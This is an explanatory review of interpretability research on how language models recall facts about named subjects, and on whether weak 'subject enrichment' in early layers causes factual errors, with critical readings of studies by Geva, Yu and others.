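# Weak subject enrichment as a cause of factual errors in language models

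## How a language model recalls a fact about a named subject

When a text names a person, company or place, the early and middle layers of a language model add facts about it to an internal vector at the end of the name. Researchers call this step subject enrichment. Later layers then pick out the fact needed to continue the sentence. Weak subject enrichment is a proposed cause of factual errors. If the early and middle layers add too little, the vector may not contain the right answer, and the model produces something else, often just as fluently.

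Weak enrichment can mean that the vector lacks the one attribute needed to answer the question, or that it lacks most information about the subject. Studies measure one or the other, which matters when comparing them.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out most of the account behind this idea in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, correctly complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In this example, Beats Music, a streaming service, is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute.

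### One query, layer by layer

Both models are decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one, taken from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries in these two models. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The answer can also be a fragment, so Geva and colleagues accept "Wash" as the start of "Washington".

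The model looks up a starting vector for each token. From then on every token has a hidden state, the vector that the model holds for that token at a given layer, and each layer (GPT-2 has 48 in the version they used, GPT-J has 28) adds something to it:

`x_l = x_(l-1) + a_l + m_l`

Here `x_l` is the hidden state of one token after layer l, and `x_(l-1)` is the hidden state that the layer received. The terms `a_l` and `m_l` are the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayers for that token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that unrolling the equation expresses any hidden state as the starting vector plus everything the sublayers have added so far. Much of the evidence on enrichment depends on this, because it lets an experimenter delete a single term of the sum and see what goes missing.

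Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. For each token, an attention sublayer computes weights over that token and the ones before it, mixes information from their hidden states according to those weights, and adds the mixture to the token's hidden state. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors learned in training, and the incoming hidden state determines the weights. Researchers often describe MLP sublayers as a store of learned associations, because a hidden state that matches a certain pattern gives large weights to the vectors associated with that pattern. In layer 20 of GPT-2, Geva and colleagues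 found a vector that contributed heavily to the hidden state for Beats Music. When they converted it to vocabulary tokens, "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS" were among the top entries. They found this example by manual inspection and did not measure how common such vectors are.

After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at the final token, "by", and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities, and "Apple" has the highest.

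Geva and colleagues describe recall as a three-step process. First, early layers, mainly through their MLP sublayers, enrich the hidden state at the end of the subject's name with many attributes of the subject. Second, information about the relation moves to the last position in the sentence. Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state and carry it to the last position.

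The experiments behind this account covered only questions that the two models answered correctly, so applying it to wrong answers requires further argument. It is also unclear how far the details generalise. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, examined 17 models and found the early MLP pattern in GPT models and most LLaMA models, whereas early attention sublayers mattered more in models built on Qwen. The broad layout seems to generalise better. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two active sites in every language model it covers: early layers at the tokens of the name, and middle-to-late layers at the last position.

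### Why the end of the name matters

The last token of a subject's name is the first position at which a decoder-only transformer has the whole name, because each hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens. If a prompt begins with "Beats Music", the model has only "Beats" at the first word, which could just as well begin a sentence about heart rates or drumming. At "Music", attention can bring in information from "Beats", so a single hidden state can represent the company.

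*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case using the name Michael Jordan. An attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP sublayers at that position combine the two parts of the name, neither of which is enough alone, to recall the association with basketball. Another attention head then moves the result to the end of the sentence.

Geva and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by letting the final position attend to only one of the subject's tokens at a time. The model usually kept its prediction when that token was the subject's last, but the prediction typically got much worse when the token was an earlier one.

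Because the model reads from left to right, nothing it computes at "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by" can depend on the fact that the sentence is about ownership. It has to load the subject's attributes before it processes the relation. This helps explain why a well-enriched hidden state holds a broad collection of related material (for Beats Music, ideally streaming, headphones and Apple). It also explains why a single missing attribute can make the model answer one question wrongly while it answers others about the same subject correctly. Word order doesn't seem to change the later part of the process much, since subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers whether the subject opened the sentence or came later.

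### Methods for looking inside

Almost all of the internal evidence on enrichment comes from four methods, each with a weakness that limits how well it can show whether enrichment was weak in a given case.

The logit lens passes a vector from the middle of the network directly through the model's output layer, which produces a ranking of the whole vocabulary. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, describes the result as the prediction the model would make if processing stopped at that layer. Geva and colleagues apply the lens to the full hidden state and count related words near the top of the ranking. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, apply it only to the outputs of MLP sublayers and look up the rank of the true answer. A hidden state could score well on the first measure and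 badly on the second.

The lens is least reliable in early layers, where enrichment starts. The output layer is suited to vectors in the form that the last layer produces, and early vectors may hold the same content in another form. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the method is biased towards some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network, and in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also treats the problem in early layers as well established. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) saw very little movement towards the final prediction through the lens in the early-to-middle layers, where other studies locate the construction of useful features. So when the lens fails to find "Apple"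 at an early layer, the attribute may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the lens cannot decode.

A knockout disables a component or a connection and measures what the model loses. Geva and colleagues set the output of an attention or MLP sublayer to zero at the last subject token for ten layers in a row, and separately stopped one position from attending to another. The method's main weakness is that networks compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which do little until the head that normally does the job is disabled, then make up a large part of the loss (about 70% in one earlier study). Lad and colleagues could delete a layer or swap two neighbouring ones and still keep 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, although doing so to the first layer was catastrophic. A small effect therefore doesn't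 prove that a component is unimportant. Zeroing can also exaggerate a component's importance, because a sublayer might never output zero in normal use, and part of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input.

Patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run or layer and measures the effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of an MLP sublayer, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the Colosseum sentence. If the prediction shifts towards "Paris", that output carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Putting a vector from a correct run into a damaged run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer. Putting a vector from the damaged run into the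 correct run tests whether the original vector was necessary. The two tests can disagree, for instance when either of two components is sufficient on its own.

Patching results depend on the pair of runs. If an Italian sentence about the Colosseum replaces "The Louvre is in", the same procedure locates where the model handles language. Many studies of factual recall add random noise to the subject's starting vectors instead of using a second sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and the choice of metric can both change the conclusion. It also offers tentative evidence that some corruptions make a model behave in ways it normally wouldn't.

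A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states. For example, a researcher could collect hidden states at the ends of many company names, label each with the owner's home country, and test whether a probe trained on them gets new companies right. If it does, the information is readable from the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues stress that a hidden state can carry information that no later layer uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, also notes that a powerful probe might work the property out for itself from other clues. One common check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. If a probe has low accuracy on the real labels, the property may be missing or the probe may be too simple to find it. To test whether the model uses the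 information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the direction that the probe found and seeing whether the model's answers change.

### Three ways to reach a wrong answer

Suppose now that a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Sony". On the recall account, the error could have arisen in any of these ways:

- The model never learned the fact. Its training data may have left out who owns Beats Music, or mentioned it too rarely to leave a usable trace, and no layer can supply "Apple" except by a lucky guess.
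- The model learned the fact but did not load it at the subject. "Apple" would come out with different wording or more context, yet in this sentence the early and middle layers fail to add it at "Music".
- The model loaded the fact but did not extract it. "Apple" is available at "Music", and the later attention heads bring forward something else.

Weak enrichment can mean either that the model never learned a fact or that it learned the fact but did not load it. Much of the dispute in this field is over which of these applies. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the model's internal states, because in both the hidden state at "Music" lacks "Apple" and the logit lens gives the same reading. But a model that never learned a fact needs more training data or more capacity, while a model that fails to load a fact it has learned might improve with better ways of retrieving it.

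The division slightly simplifies how the networks work. Some attention heads store pairs of subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the right answer could in principle appear even if the MLP sublayers never added it at the subject. An error in passing on the relation would look like failed extraction, even though the extraction heads might be working normally. An attribute also counts as "loaded" only if it is in a form that some existing method can detect.

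Existing studies also divide factual errors in different ways. Yu and colleagues separate enrichment hallucinations from extraction hallucinations by whether the true answer appears in the MLP outputs at the last subject token, but this test doesn't show whether the model ever learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's behaviour. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that originally led up to it, and then tests whether the model can also answer ordinary questions about it. This measures what the model has learned, but when the model fails to recall an encoded fact, its answers alone can't show whether enrichment or extraction failed. Showing that a model learned a fact and then failed to load it requires both kinds of measurement on the same fact in the same model.

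## Experiments that disable parts of a model when it answers correctly

Researchers can test whether enrichment matters by disabling it. Geva and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both models are small by today's standards, but later studies still use the study's measurements.

The prompts came from CounterFact, a public collection of sentences that each state one fact about a named subject. The team removed the attribute from the end of each sentence and kept only prompts where the model's top prediction was right, leaving 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

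The first experiment tested whether the prediction depends on the subject's tokens. Blocking attention from the last position to those tokens in a band of middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Part of that drop is an artefact, because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt disrupts these models whatever the token is, and the subject often comes first. With the first token left unblocked, the drop was up to 40%. The last position therefore does draw important information from the subject's tokens, fairly late in the network.

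### The attributes rate

To find out what the name's hidden state contains by then, Geva and colleagues devised the attributes rate. They read the hidden state through the logit lens, take the 50 highest-ranked tokens, and count how many belong to a set of words related to the subject. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which reuses the measure for specialist keywords, writes it as a formula:

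`attributes rate = |top-k tokens ∩ A_s| / k × 100%`

Here `A_s` is the set of related words for subject s, and k was 50 in the original study.

To build a set of tokens for each subject, the team fetched 100 Wikipedia paragraphs using BM25, a standard search algorithm based on matching words. They kept only paragraphs where the subject's exact name appeared in the text or in a title, which left about 58 per subject for GPT-2's prompts and 54 for GPT-J's. They then split these into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and anything shorter than three characters. The final sets averaged 1,154 tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J.

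A token counts as related if it appears in a paragraph with the subject's name, whether or not it is true of the subject. For example, GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", and all four would count if his paragraphs mentioned them.

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Randomly chosen tokens would score around 2%, since the sets cover about that share of the vocabulary. The rate was much lower at the first token of the name, at the token after the name and at the end of the prompt. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, for example, GPT-2's top tokens at layer 25 were mostly generic ("Jr", "senior", "Architects"), but by layer 35 they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

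The starting vectors of the name's tokens don't account for this. The starting vector of the best single token in each name scored 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. Averaging all of a name's starting vectors gave scores of 4.1% and 11.5%.

A small example shows how to read the measure. Take two made-up singers, one famous and one obscure, with invented numbers throughout:

| | Famous singer | Obscure singer |
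|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the related set | 1,200 | 150 |
| Top-50 tokens that are in the set | 24 | 6 |
| Attributes rate | 48% | 12% |
| Rank of the singer's birthplace in the hidden state | 700th | 90th |

The obscure singer scores a quarter as high, but some of the gap may come from how the rate is measured rather than from weak enrichment. Fewer Wikipedia paragraphs mention an obscure singer, so the related set is smaller, and a relevant token in the top 50 can fail to count because no paragraph contains it. Anyone who uses the rate to compare famous and obscure subjects needs to correct for this. Geva and colleagues reported averages over all their subjects and didn't make that comparison.

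The last row is more useful for a question about birthplace. The obscure singer's birthplace ranks higher than the famous singer's, so a model might well answer correctly for the obscure singer and incorrectly for the famous one. The attributes rate measures how much a hidden state holds about the subject in general, so it can't be used to determine whether one particular attribute is available.

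When GPT-2's attention sublayers extracted the right answer, that answer's average rank in the subject's hidden state was about 1,000th out of some 50,000 tokens. A few very poor ranks could be skewing the average, but it suggests that a model can recall an attribute that ranks far outside the top 50.

### Removing the updates

To find out which sublayers produce the related words, Geva and colleagues disabled either the MLP or the attention outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2, ten layers at a time. They then measured that token's attributes rate at layer 40, where it is normally high. Removing early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88% of its normal value on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed similar trends.

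These results are stronger evidence than the rising rate alone. Part of that rise could reflect the logit lens working better in later layers. The knockouts mostly avoid this problem because they compare readings from the same layer with and without the removed outputs.

These experiments, however, measure related words rather than the answer. To connect enrichment to the answer, the researchers looked for extraction events, in which the top token in an attention sublayer's output at the last position matches the model's final prediction. They found at least one in 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts and 76.7% of GPT-J's. Then they simulated enrichment that stops early. They saved the subject's hidden states from a layer near the bottom of the network and fed them to the attention sublayers at every later layer, in place of the fully enriched ones. The share of prompts with an extraction event fell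 by up to 50%. Doing the same to other words' hidden states had a weaker effect.

So attention's ability to extract the answer depends on enrichment. But even in GPT-2, nearly a third of the correct answers showed no extraction event in any attention sublayer. Either the model has other ways of reaching the right token or the lens misses some events.

### What correct answers leave open

The models answered all of these prompts correctly, so the results show that recall needs enrichment, at least in these two models, but not that weak enrichment causes natural errors. Setting ten layers of output to zero is far more disruptive than whatever happens when GPT-2 processes the name of an obscure footballer. Attributing errors to weak enrichment requires examining wrong answers, for instance by checking how highly the true answer ranks at the subject position.

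Another problem is that a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be guessing from the Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that researchers commonly use for GPT-2. They judged that the model probably relied on shallow cues like this one for 510 of them. For 365, the subject had so few Wikipedia page views that the model had probably never memorised the fact.

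They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shallow cues and guesswork, and tested GPT-2 and two Llama 2 models. In one experiment they added noise to the subject's starting vectors and restored one internal state at a time. Only the exact-recall prompts showed a clear peak in the effect of restoring the middle-layer MLP sublayers at the last subject token. A mix with roughly a third of each type also showed the peak. An average over correct answers can therefore look like recall even when many of those answers came from shallow cues or guesswork.

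Blocking attention to the subject had a similar effect in GPT-2. The probability of the prediction fell by about 80% when it was based on exact recall and about 40% when it was based on guesswork, with no such drop when it was based on shallow cues.

The shallow-cue prompts used invented names, so the models had no facts to load and enrichment was about as weak as it can get. The models still gave consistent, confident-looking predictions, based on things like the sound of the name or the wording of the question. If real but obscure subjects work the same way, weak enrichment would produce fluent guesses, some of them correct. However, Saynova and colleagues say that their sorting filters let some doubtful cases through, and that their results changed depending on whether they looked at high- or low-probability predictions.

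### Newer models and other families

Choe and colleagues used similar knockouts in their comparison of model families, with 100 correctly completed prompts. They zeroed five layers at a time and used a looser version of the attributes rate, which counts a token if its meaning is close enough to a word in the related set. ("Laptop" would count for "computer", while "cinema" would narrowly miss for "movie".)

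These experiments also showed that GPT models depend on early MLPs and Qwen models on early attention. DeepSeek's distilled models (existing models given further training on a stronger model's outputs) mostly behaved like the models they started from. The one built on LLaMA depended on early MLPs, while the 14-billion-parameter one built on Qwen depended on both kinds of sublayer. But LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved more like Qwen, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation gave inconsistent results.

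Another test by Choe and colleagues suggests that MLP layers matter more than attention in Qwen. They corrupted the subject, restored its hidden state, and then kept one sublayer's output corrupted to measure how much of the recovery this undid. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, doing this to the attention layer with the most concentrated effect undid only 8% of the recovery, against 84% for the equivalent MLP layer. Choe and colleagues think this test underrates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer fails. That's plausible, but it doesn't explain the large MLP effect. The safest reading is that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT models, and that early MLPs remain important in both.

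The experiments didn't reveal a cause for the difference. Names with a single token gave the same pattern, so Qwen's attention isn't just joining the pieces of long names. Differences in MLP size, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size didn't match the results either. In the single-token test, the word right after the subject became more important in every model. Some recall may therefore happen just after the name, where a measurement at the last subject token would miss it. In a Qwen model, measuring only MLP outputs could also miss whatever attention adds.

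The most recent test supports a role for early MLPs in several model families. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cancelled the early MLP outputs at the subject in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2. They then measured the correct answer's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The logit fell by 3.10 to 5.46. If a rival token's logit stayed the same, a fall of 3.10 would make the correct answer about 22 times less likely relative to that rival, and a fall of 5.46 about 235 times. This links early MLPs to the answer more directly than the 2023 knockouts, which measured only the effect on related words.

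The result still doesn't show that the missing attributes caused the damage, because cancelling an MLP output removes everything in it, not only attributes. Kukreja and colleagues also measured how strongly each MLP output favours the subject's own attributes over those of a different subject. The preference appeared in all five models but, excluding the final layer, was usually strongest late in the network (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example). Early outputs might hold the same attributes in a form that the lens can't detect. They might also do something else that later layers depend on, such as identifying who or what the name refers to.

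*Too Late to Recall* reports that two models that accept images, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, use a similar pathway whether the subject is given as a name or a picture. Three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, don't. The underlying language models recall facts with early MLPs at the tokens of the name, but the LLaVA models fail to use those MLPs when the subject is in a picture. In this unusual case, a model seems to have learned a fact but can't retrieve it, though a picture is a very different input from an unfamiliar name.

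The models in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest current systems.

### Adding up partial contributions

If the early layers supply only a little about the subject, the model may still reach the right answer, because the subject isn't its only source of evidence. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked at what different components add to the final scores in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts. They found four kinds of contribution. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they work roughly like this:

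- Subject heads are attention heads that read from the name and raise tokens connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read from the words "is in the country of" and raise the names of many countries, with no particular preference for Italy.
- Mixed heads read from both places.
- MLP sublayers at the last position also raise many countries at once.

The model answers "Italy" because it is the only token whose logit is raised by the subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs alike. Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered the correct answer's logit. The subject heads aren't very selective, and some raise "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.

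On this account, weak enrichment reduces the correct answer's lead over other candidates but does not always cause an error. Suppose that any question about a country adds 2.0 to the score for "Italy", 2.3 to "France" and 1.9 to "Spain", and that a well-enriched "Colosseum" adds another 3.0 to "Italy". Italy wins with 5.0. If enrichment is weak and the subject adds only 0.5, Italy still wins by 2.5 to 2.3. If it adds only 0.2, France wins by 2.3 to 2.2. When weak enrichment does cause an error, the wrong answer will tend to be of the right type, such as another country.

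How much a model can lose and still answer correctly seems to depend on the question. When Chughtai and colleagues cut the subject heads' direct contribution to the output, the loss (a penalty that grows as the right answer becomes less probable) rose by 17% for questions about an athlete's sport but by 250% for questions about a country. The model may still rely heavily on the subject for the sport questions, since the mixed heads also read from it and cutting those raised the loss by 346%.

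This small study examined one relatively small model and counted an answer as correct if it ranked anywhere in the top ten. The division of labour was already less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where one relation head often favoured the right sport for the athlete because earlier attention had copied information about the athlete onto the relation's words. When the team blocked that copying, the head no longer favoured the right sport. They expect larger models to use even more sophisticated circuits.

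The right answer's score can also fall while enrichment stays intact, so a low score isn't enough to diagnose weak enrichment. Kukreja and colleagues put irrelevant sentences in front of factual prompts. In one example, adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Across their tests, the MLP outputs at the subject favoured the subject's attributes about as strongly as before. Much of the drop in score arose at the last position. Replacing the outputs of the middle layers' attention heads there with those from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 41% to 90% of the lost score.

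## Wrong answers traced to the subject's representation

Yu and colleagues tested the enrichment account on facts that models get wrong without any interference. They collected tens of thousands of errors from three models and sorted them into enrichment hallucinations, where the right answer never ranked highly in the MLP outputs at the last subject token, and extraction hallucinations, where it did. ("Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a fluent but false output.)

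This is the most direct evidence that weak enrichment causes naturally occurring errors. It is stronger evidence that such errors exist than it is for any estimate of how common they are.

### Collecting the errors

The questions came from ParaRel, a public collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences with several wordings for each fact. Yu and colleagues kept twelve relations in which each subject has a single right answer, such as a country's capital, a company's headquarters or a person's native language. That gave about 80,000 queries. Their counts for these relations total only 9,543, so each fact probably appears in about eight wordings, and the sample is less varied than 80,000 separate facts would be.

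They ran the queries through Llama-2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J. For each query they took the most probable capitalised next token and counted it as correct if it matched the start of the right answer. They dropped queries where none of the model's top 50 predictions was capitalised, which removed more than half of the queries for GPT-J.

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
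|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment share of errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction share of errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Some of the wrong answers aren't clear failures of recall. Llama-2 completed a sentence about Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace with "Russia", which counts as an error because the data lists Germany, although Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg. Yu and colleagues still use this case as their main illustration of an extraction hallucination. In one of their enrichment examples, the model completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April" instead of "Ukraine". A date is a natural way to continue that sentence, so the error may come from the ambiguous prompt rather than from missing information about the subject.

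Two of the twelve relations have sample answers in lower case ("protein" and "glove"), although Yu and colleagues write that they kept only capitalised answers. If queries like these stayed in, the models could not have got them right.

### The 1% rule

Using the logit lens, Yu and colleagues scored each token o at layer l as

`score = e_o · LayerNorm(m_s)`

Here `m_s` is the output of layer l's MLP sublayer at the last subject token, and `LayerNorm` rescales it to a standard size, as the model does before its output layer. The vector `e_o` is the output matrix's row for token o. The score is the dot product of `e_o` and the rescaled `m_s`.

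Scoring every token in the vocabulary at each layer gives a ranking for that layer, and Yu and colleagues recorded the right answer's best rank across layers. An error counts as an extraction hallucination if that rank is in the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 or better in Llama-2, 502 or better in Pythia and GPT-J) and as an enrichment hallucination otherwise. They chose this cut-off after seeing that the right answer reached the top 1% for the vast majority of queries the models answered correctly but missed it for a significant portion of those they answered incorrectly.

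Take two invented errors by Llama-2. Asked where a made-up company called Tarn Valley Ferries has its headquarters, it answers "Paris" instead of "Oslo". Asked for the record label of a made-up singer, Lena Marsh, it answers "Columbia" instead of "Decca". Suppose that the right answers rank as follows in four of the 32 layers, and worse in all the others:

| | "Oslo" | "Decca" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 9,400 | 5,200 |
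| Layer 14 | 212 | 1,450 |
| Layer 22 | 1,900 | 610 |
| Layer 30 | 3,300 | 880 |
| Best rank | 212 | 610 |
| Label | Extraction hallucination | Enrichment hallucination |

"Oslo" passes because of a single layer, while "Decca" fails even though it ranks in the top 2% of a 32,000-token vocabulary and stays fairly high over several layers.

Yu and colleagues then averaged the scores by layer. In the early and middle MLP outputs, the right answer scored about as high when the model made an extraction hallucination as when it answered correctly, and much lower when it made an enrichment hallucination. This is weak confirmation, because they had sorted the errors by nearly the same measurement.

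Their attention results are more informative. They measured how strongly the attention output at the last position favoured the right answer over the 100 tokens that ranked highest at the subject. This preference was much weaker for both kinds of error than for correct answers. For enrichment hallucinations, they explain this weaker preference by saying that attention can't pick out an answer that the MLPs never supplied.

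### Restoring one output at a time

To test whether the early MLPs contribute to the errors, Yu and colleagues ran each wrongly answered query three times:

1. They ran the query normally and recorded how strongly the model preferred the wrong answer to the right one, as `y = log(p(wrong) / p(right))`.
2. They added random noise to the subject's starting vectors, kept the noise samples that reduced this preference, and recorded the new value, y′.
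3. They kept the noise but put back one sublayer output from the normal run, and recorded the value again, y″.

If the preference for the wrong answer rises sharply in the third run, the restored output was helping to produce the error. The biggest effects came from lower-layer MLP outputs at the subject for enrichment hallucinations, and mostly from upper-layer attention outputs at the last position for extraction hallucinations. The pattern held in all three models.

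The published definition of the effect, y″ − y, appears to contain a mistake, since it compares the third run with the first. The first version of the paper, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (2024), has y″ − y′, which compares the third run with the second and matches the procedure. The average values of y and y′ were 11.7 and 2.3. If restoring an output raised the value from 2.3 to 3.3, the effect would be 1.0 by the original formula and −8.4 by the published one. The scales on the published heat maps start at zero, so Yu and colleagues probably used the original formula and omitted a prime mark in the write-up. The mistake wouldn't affect which layers rank highest, because the two formulas differ by a constant for a given query and noise sample.

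The averages are a bigger problem for the interpretation. A log ratio of 11.7 means the wrong answer is about 120,000 times as likely as the right one, and 2.3 means it is about 10 times as likely. So in the noisy runs, which Yu and colleagues treat as examples of the model being truthful, the wrong answer was still more likely on average.

Adding noise to a name mostly weakens whatever was pushing the model towards the wrong answer, and doesn't give the model a fact it lacks. Suppose the early MLPs respond to a foreign-sounding company name by boosting "Japan". Restoring their output would bring "Japan" back whether or not the model had ever stored the company's real country. The experiment therefore shows that early MLP outputs at the subject contribute to the wrong answer, but not that a missing attribute caused the error. A more direct test would insert an MLP output that carries the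 right answer, perhaps from a different sentence about the same subject that the model completes correctly, and check whether the error disappears.

Single outputs also had modest effects. The heat-map scales reach about 1.5 at most, whereas the noise lowered the log ratio by 9.4 on average.

### How else the two groups differ

Yu and colleagues wanted to check that their two categories weren't just a product of how they had sorted the errors. They compared the groups on features that don't come from the ranking, averaged over the three models:

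| | Enrichment hallucinations | Extraction hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of subject with wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Robustness to noise | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Yu and colleagues describe the subjects of enrichment hallucinations as relatively unknown, but the association scores support this only indirectly. Each score is the product of the starting vectors for the subject's and answer's names, calculated in the same way as the lens score. It doesn't count how often training texts mention the subject, either alone or alongside the answer. The product also increases with the length of either vector, which may have nothing to do with the pair.

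When noise was added to the name, robustness, the share of noise samples that fail to make the model prefer the right answer, was 86% for enrichment hallucinations but only 45% for extraction hallucinations. Yu and colleagues suggest that in extraction hallucinations the model has already retrieved the right answer and is one step away from choosing it. The association scores suggest another explanation. In extraction hallucinations the wrong answer is strongly linked to the name, so noise on the name removes much of its support. In enrichment hallucinations the wrong answer may depend little on the name, so the noise has less effect.

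Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they produce enrichment hallucinations, but those errors have the lower entropy in the published table. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so lower entropy means more certainty. The claim was probably left over from the first version of the paper, where enrichment hallucinations had the higher entropy (4.39 against 4.17). The difference is small in both versions, and it reversed when the team changed the models and the sorting rule, so it is poor evidence for either conclusion.

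### The earlier way of sorting

In the first version, Yu and colleagues sorted errors by causal effect instead of rank. They compared the average effect of restoring lower-layer outputs at the subject with that of restoring upper-layer outputs at the last position, and labelled each error by whichever effect was larger. Of Llama-2's 6,097 errors, 31.9% were "early-site", compared with the 22.1% that the 1% rule later classed as enrichment hallucinations.

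It is hard to tell how closely the two groups correspond, because the sets of queries differed and Yu and colleagues didn't report how many individual errors get the same label from both methods. The earlier method also measured the subject's effect at the first token of the name, before the model has read the rest. It can detect a problem with how the model processes the name, but the problem isn't necessarily weak enrichment at the last subject token.

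The paper's first version includes a training experiment that the published version omits. Yu and colleagues took 32 snapshots of a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at regular intervals during training. They tracked how strongly its lower-layer MLPs favoured the right answers to queries that the finished model would get right or wrong. For correct answers and late-site errors, the MLPs gradually came to favour the right answer over roughly the first half of training. For early-site errors, the MLPs never came to favour the right answer, and their scores for it became negative. The upper attention sublayers learned to pick out right answers only after the lower MLPs had mostly finished improving, and only for queries that the finished model answered correctly.

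If the lens readings are accurate, the early-site errors didn't come from facts that the MLPs had loaded earlier in training and then lost. The negative scores don't show that the MLPs made the right answer less likely, though, because a prediction depends only on how a token scores relative to others. The scores are also averages over a whole group in one small model, so they could hide individual facts that the model learned and then forgot.

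### The repair method

Yu and colleagues also tried to fix both kinds of error by fine-tuning the models. They added one training term that raises the right answer in the MLP outputs and another that favours it over the wrong answer in the attention outputs. On reworded versions of real Google questions that Llama-2 had previously got wrong, accuracy reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. But they used the two terms together and reported no test of the enrichment term alone, so the gain can't be credited to better enrichment. They also applied both terms to layers 20 to 25, well above the layers they had linked to enrichment hallucinations in their experiment.

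### Problems with the 1% rule

The rule checks only the first token of the right answer, so it can't measure how much a hidden state holds about the subject in general. Suppose Lena Marsh is famous and the MLP outputs for her name are full of her songs, her home town and her genre. Her error still counts as an enrichment hallucination because "Decca" misses the cut-off. Tarn Valley Ferries might be so obscure that its outputs contain only unrelated European cities, but its error counts as an extraction hallucination because "Oslo" is one of them. The labels could be right if weak enrichment means only that the vector lacks the one attribute needed. Anyone who reads them as a measure of how much information the model holds about each subject will wrongly rank Tarn Valley Ferries above Lena Marsh.

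The rule also does not measure how much an MLP sublayer adds to the hidden state. `LayerNorm` rescales each output to a standard size, so a small output and a large one that point in the same direction produce the same ranking. A sublayer that contributes almost nothing can therefore put the right answer in the top 1%.

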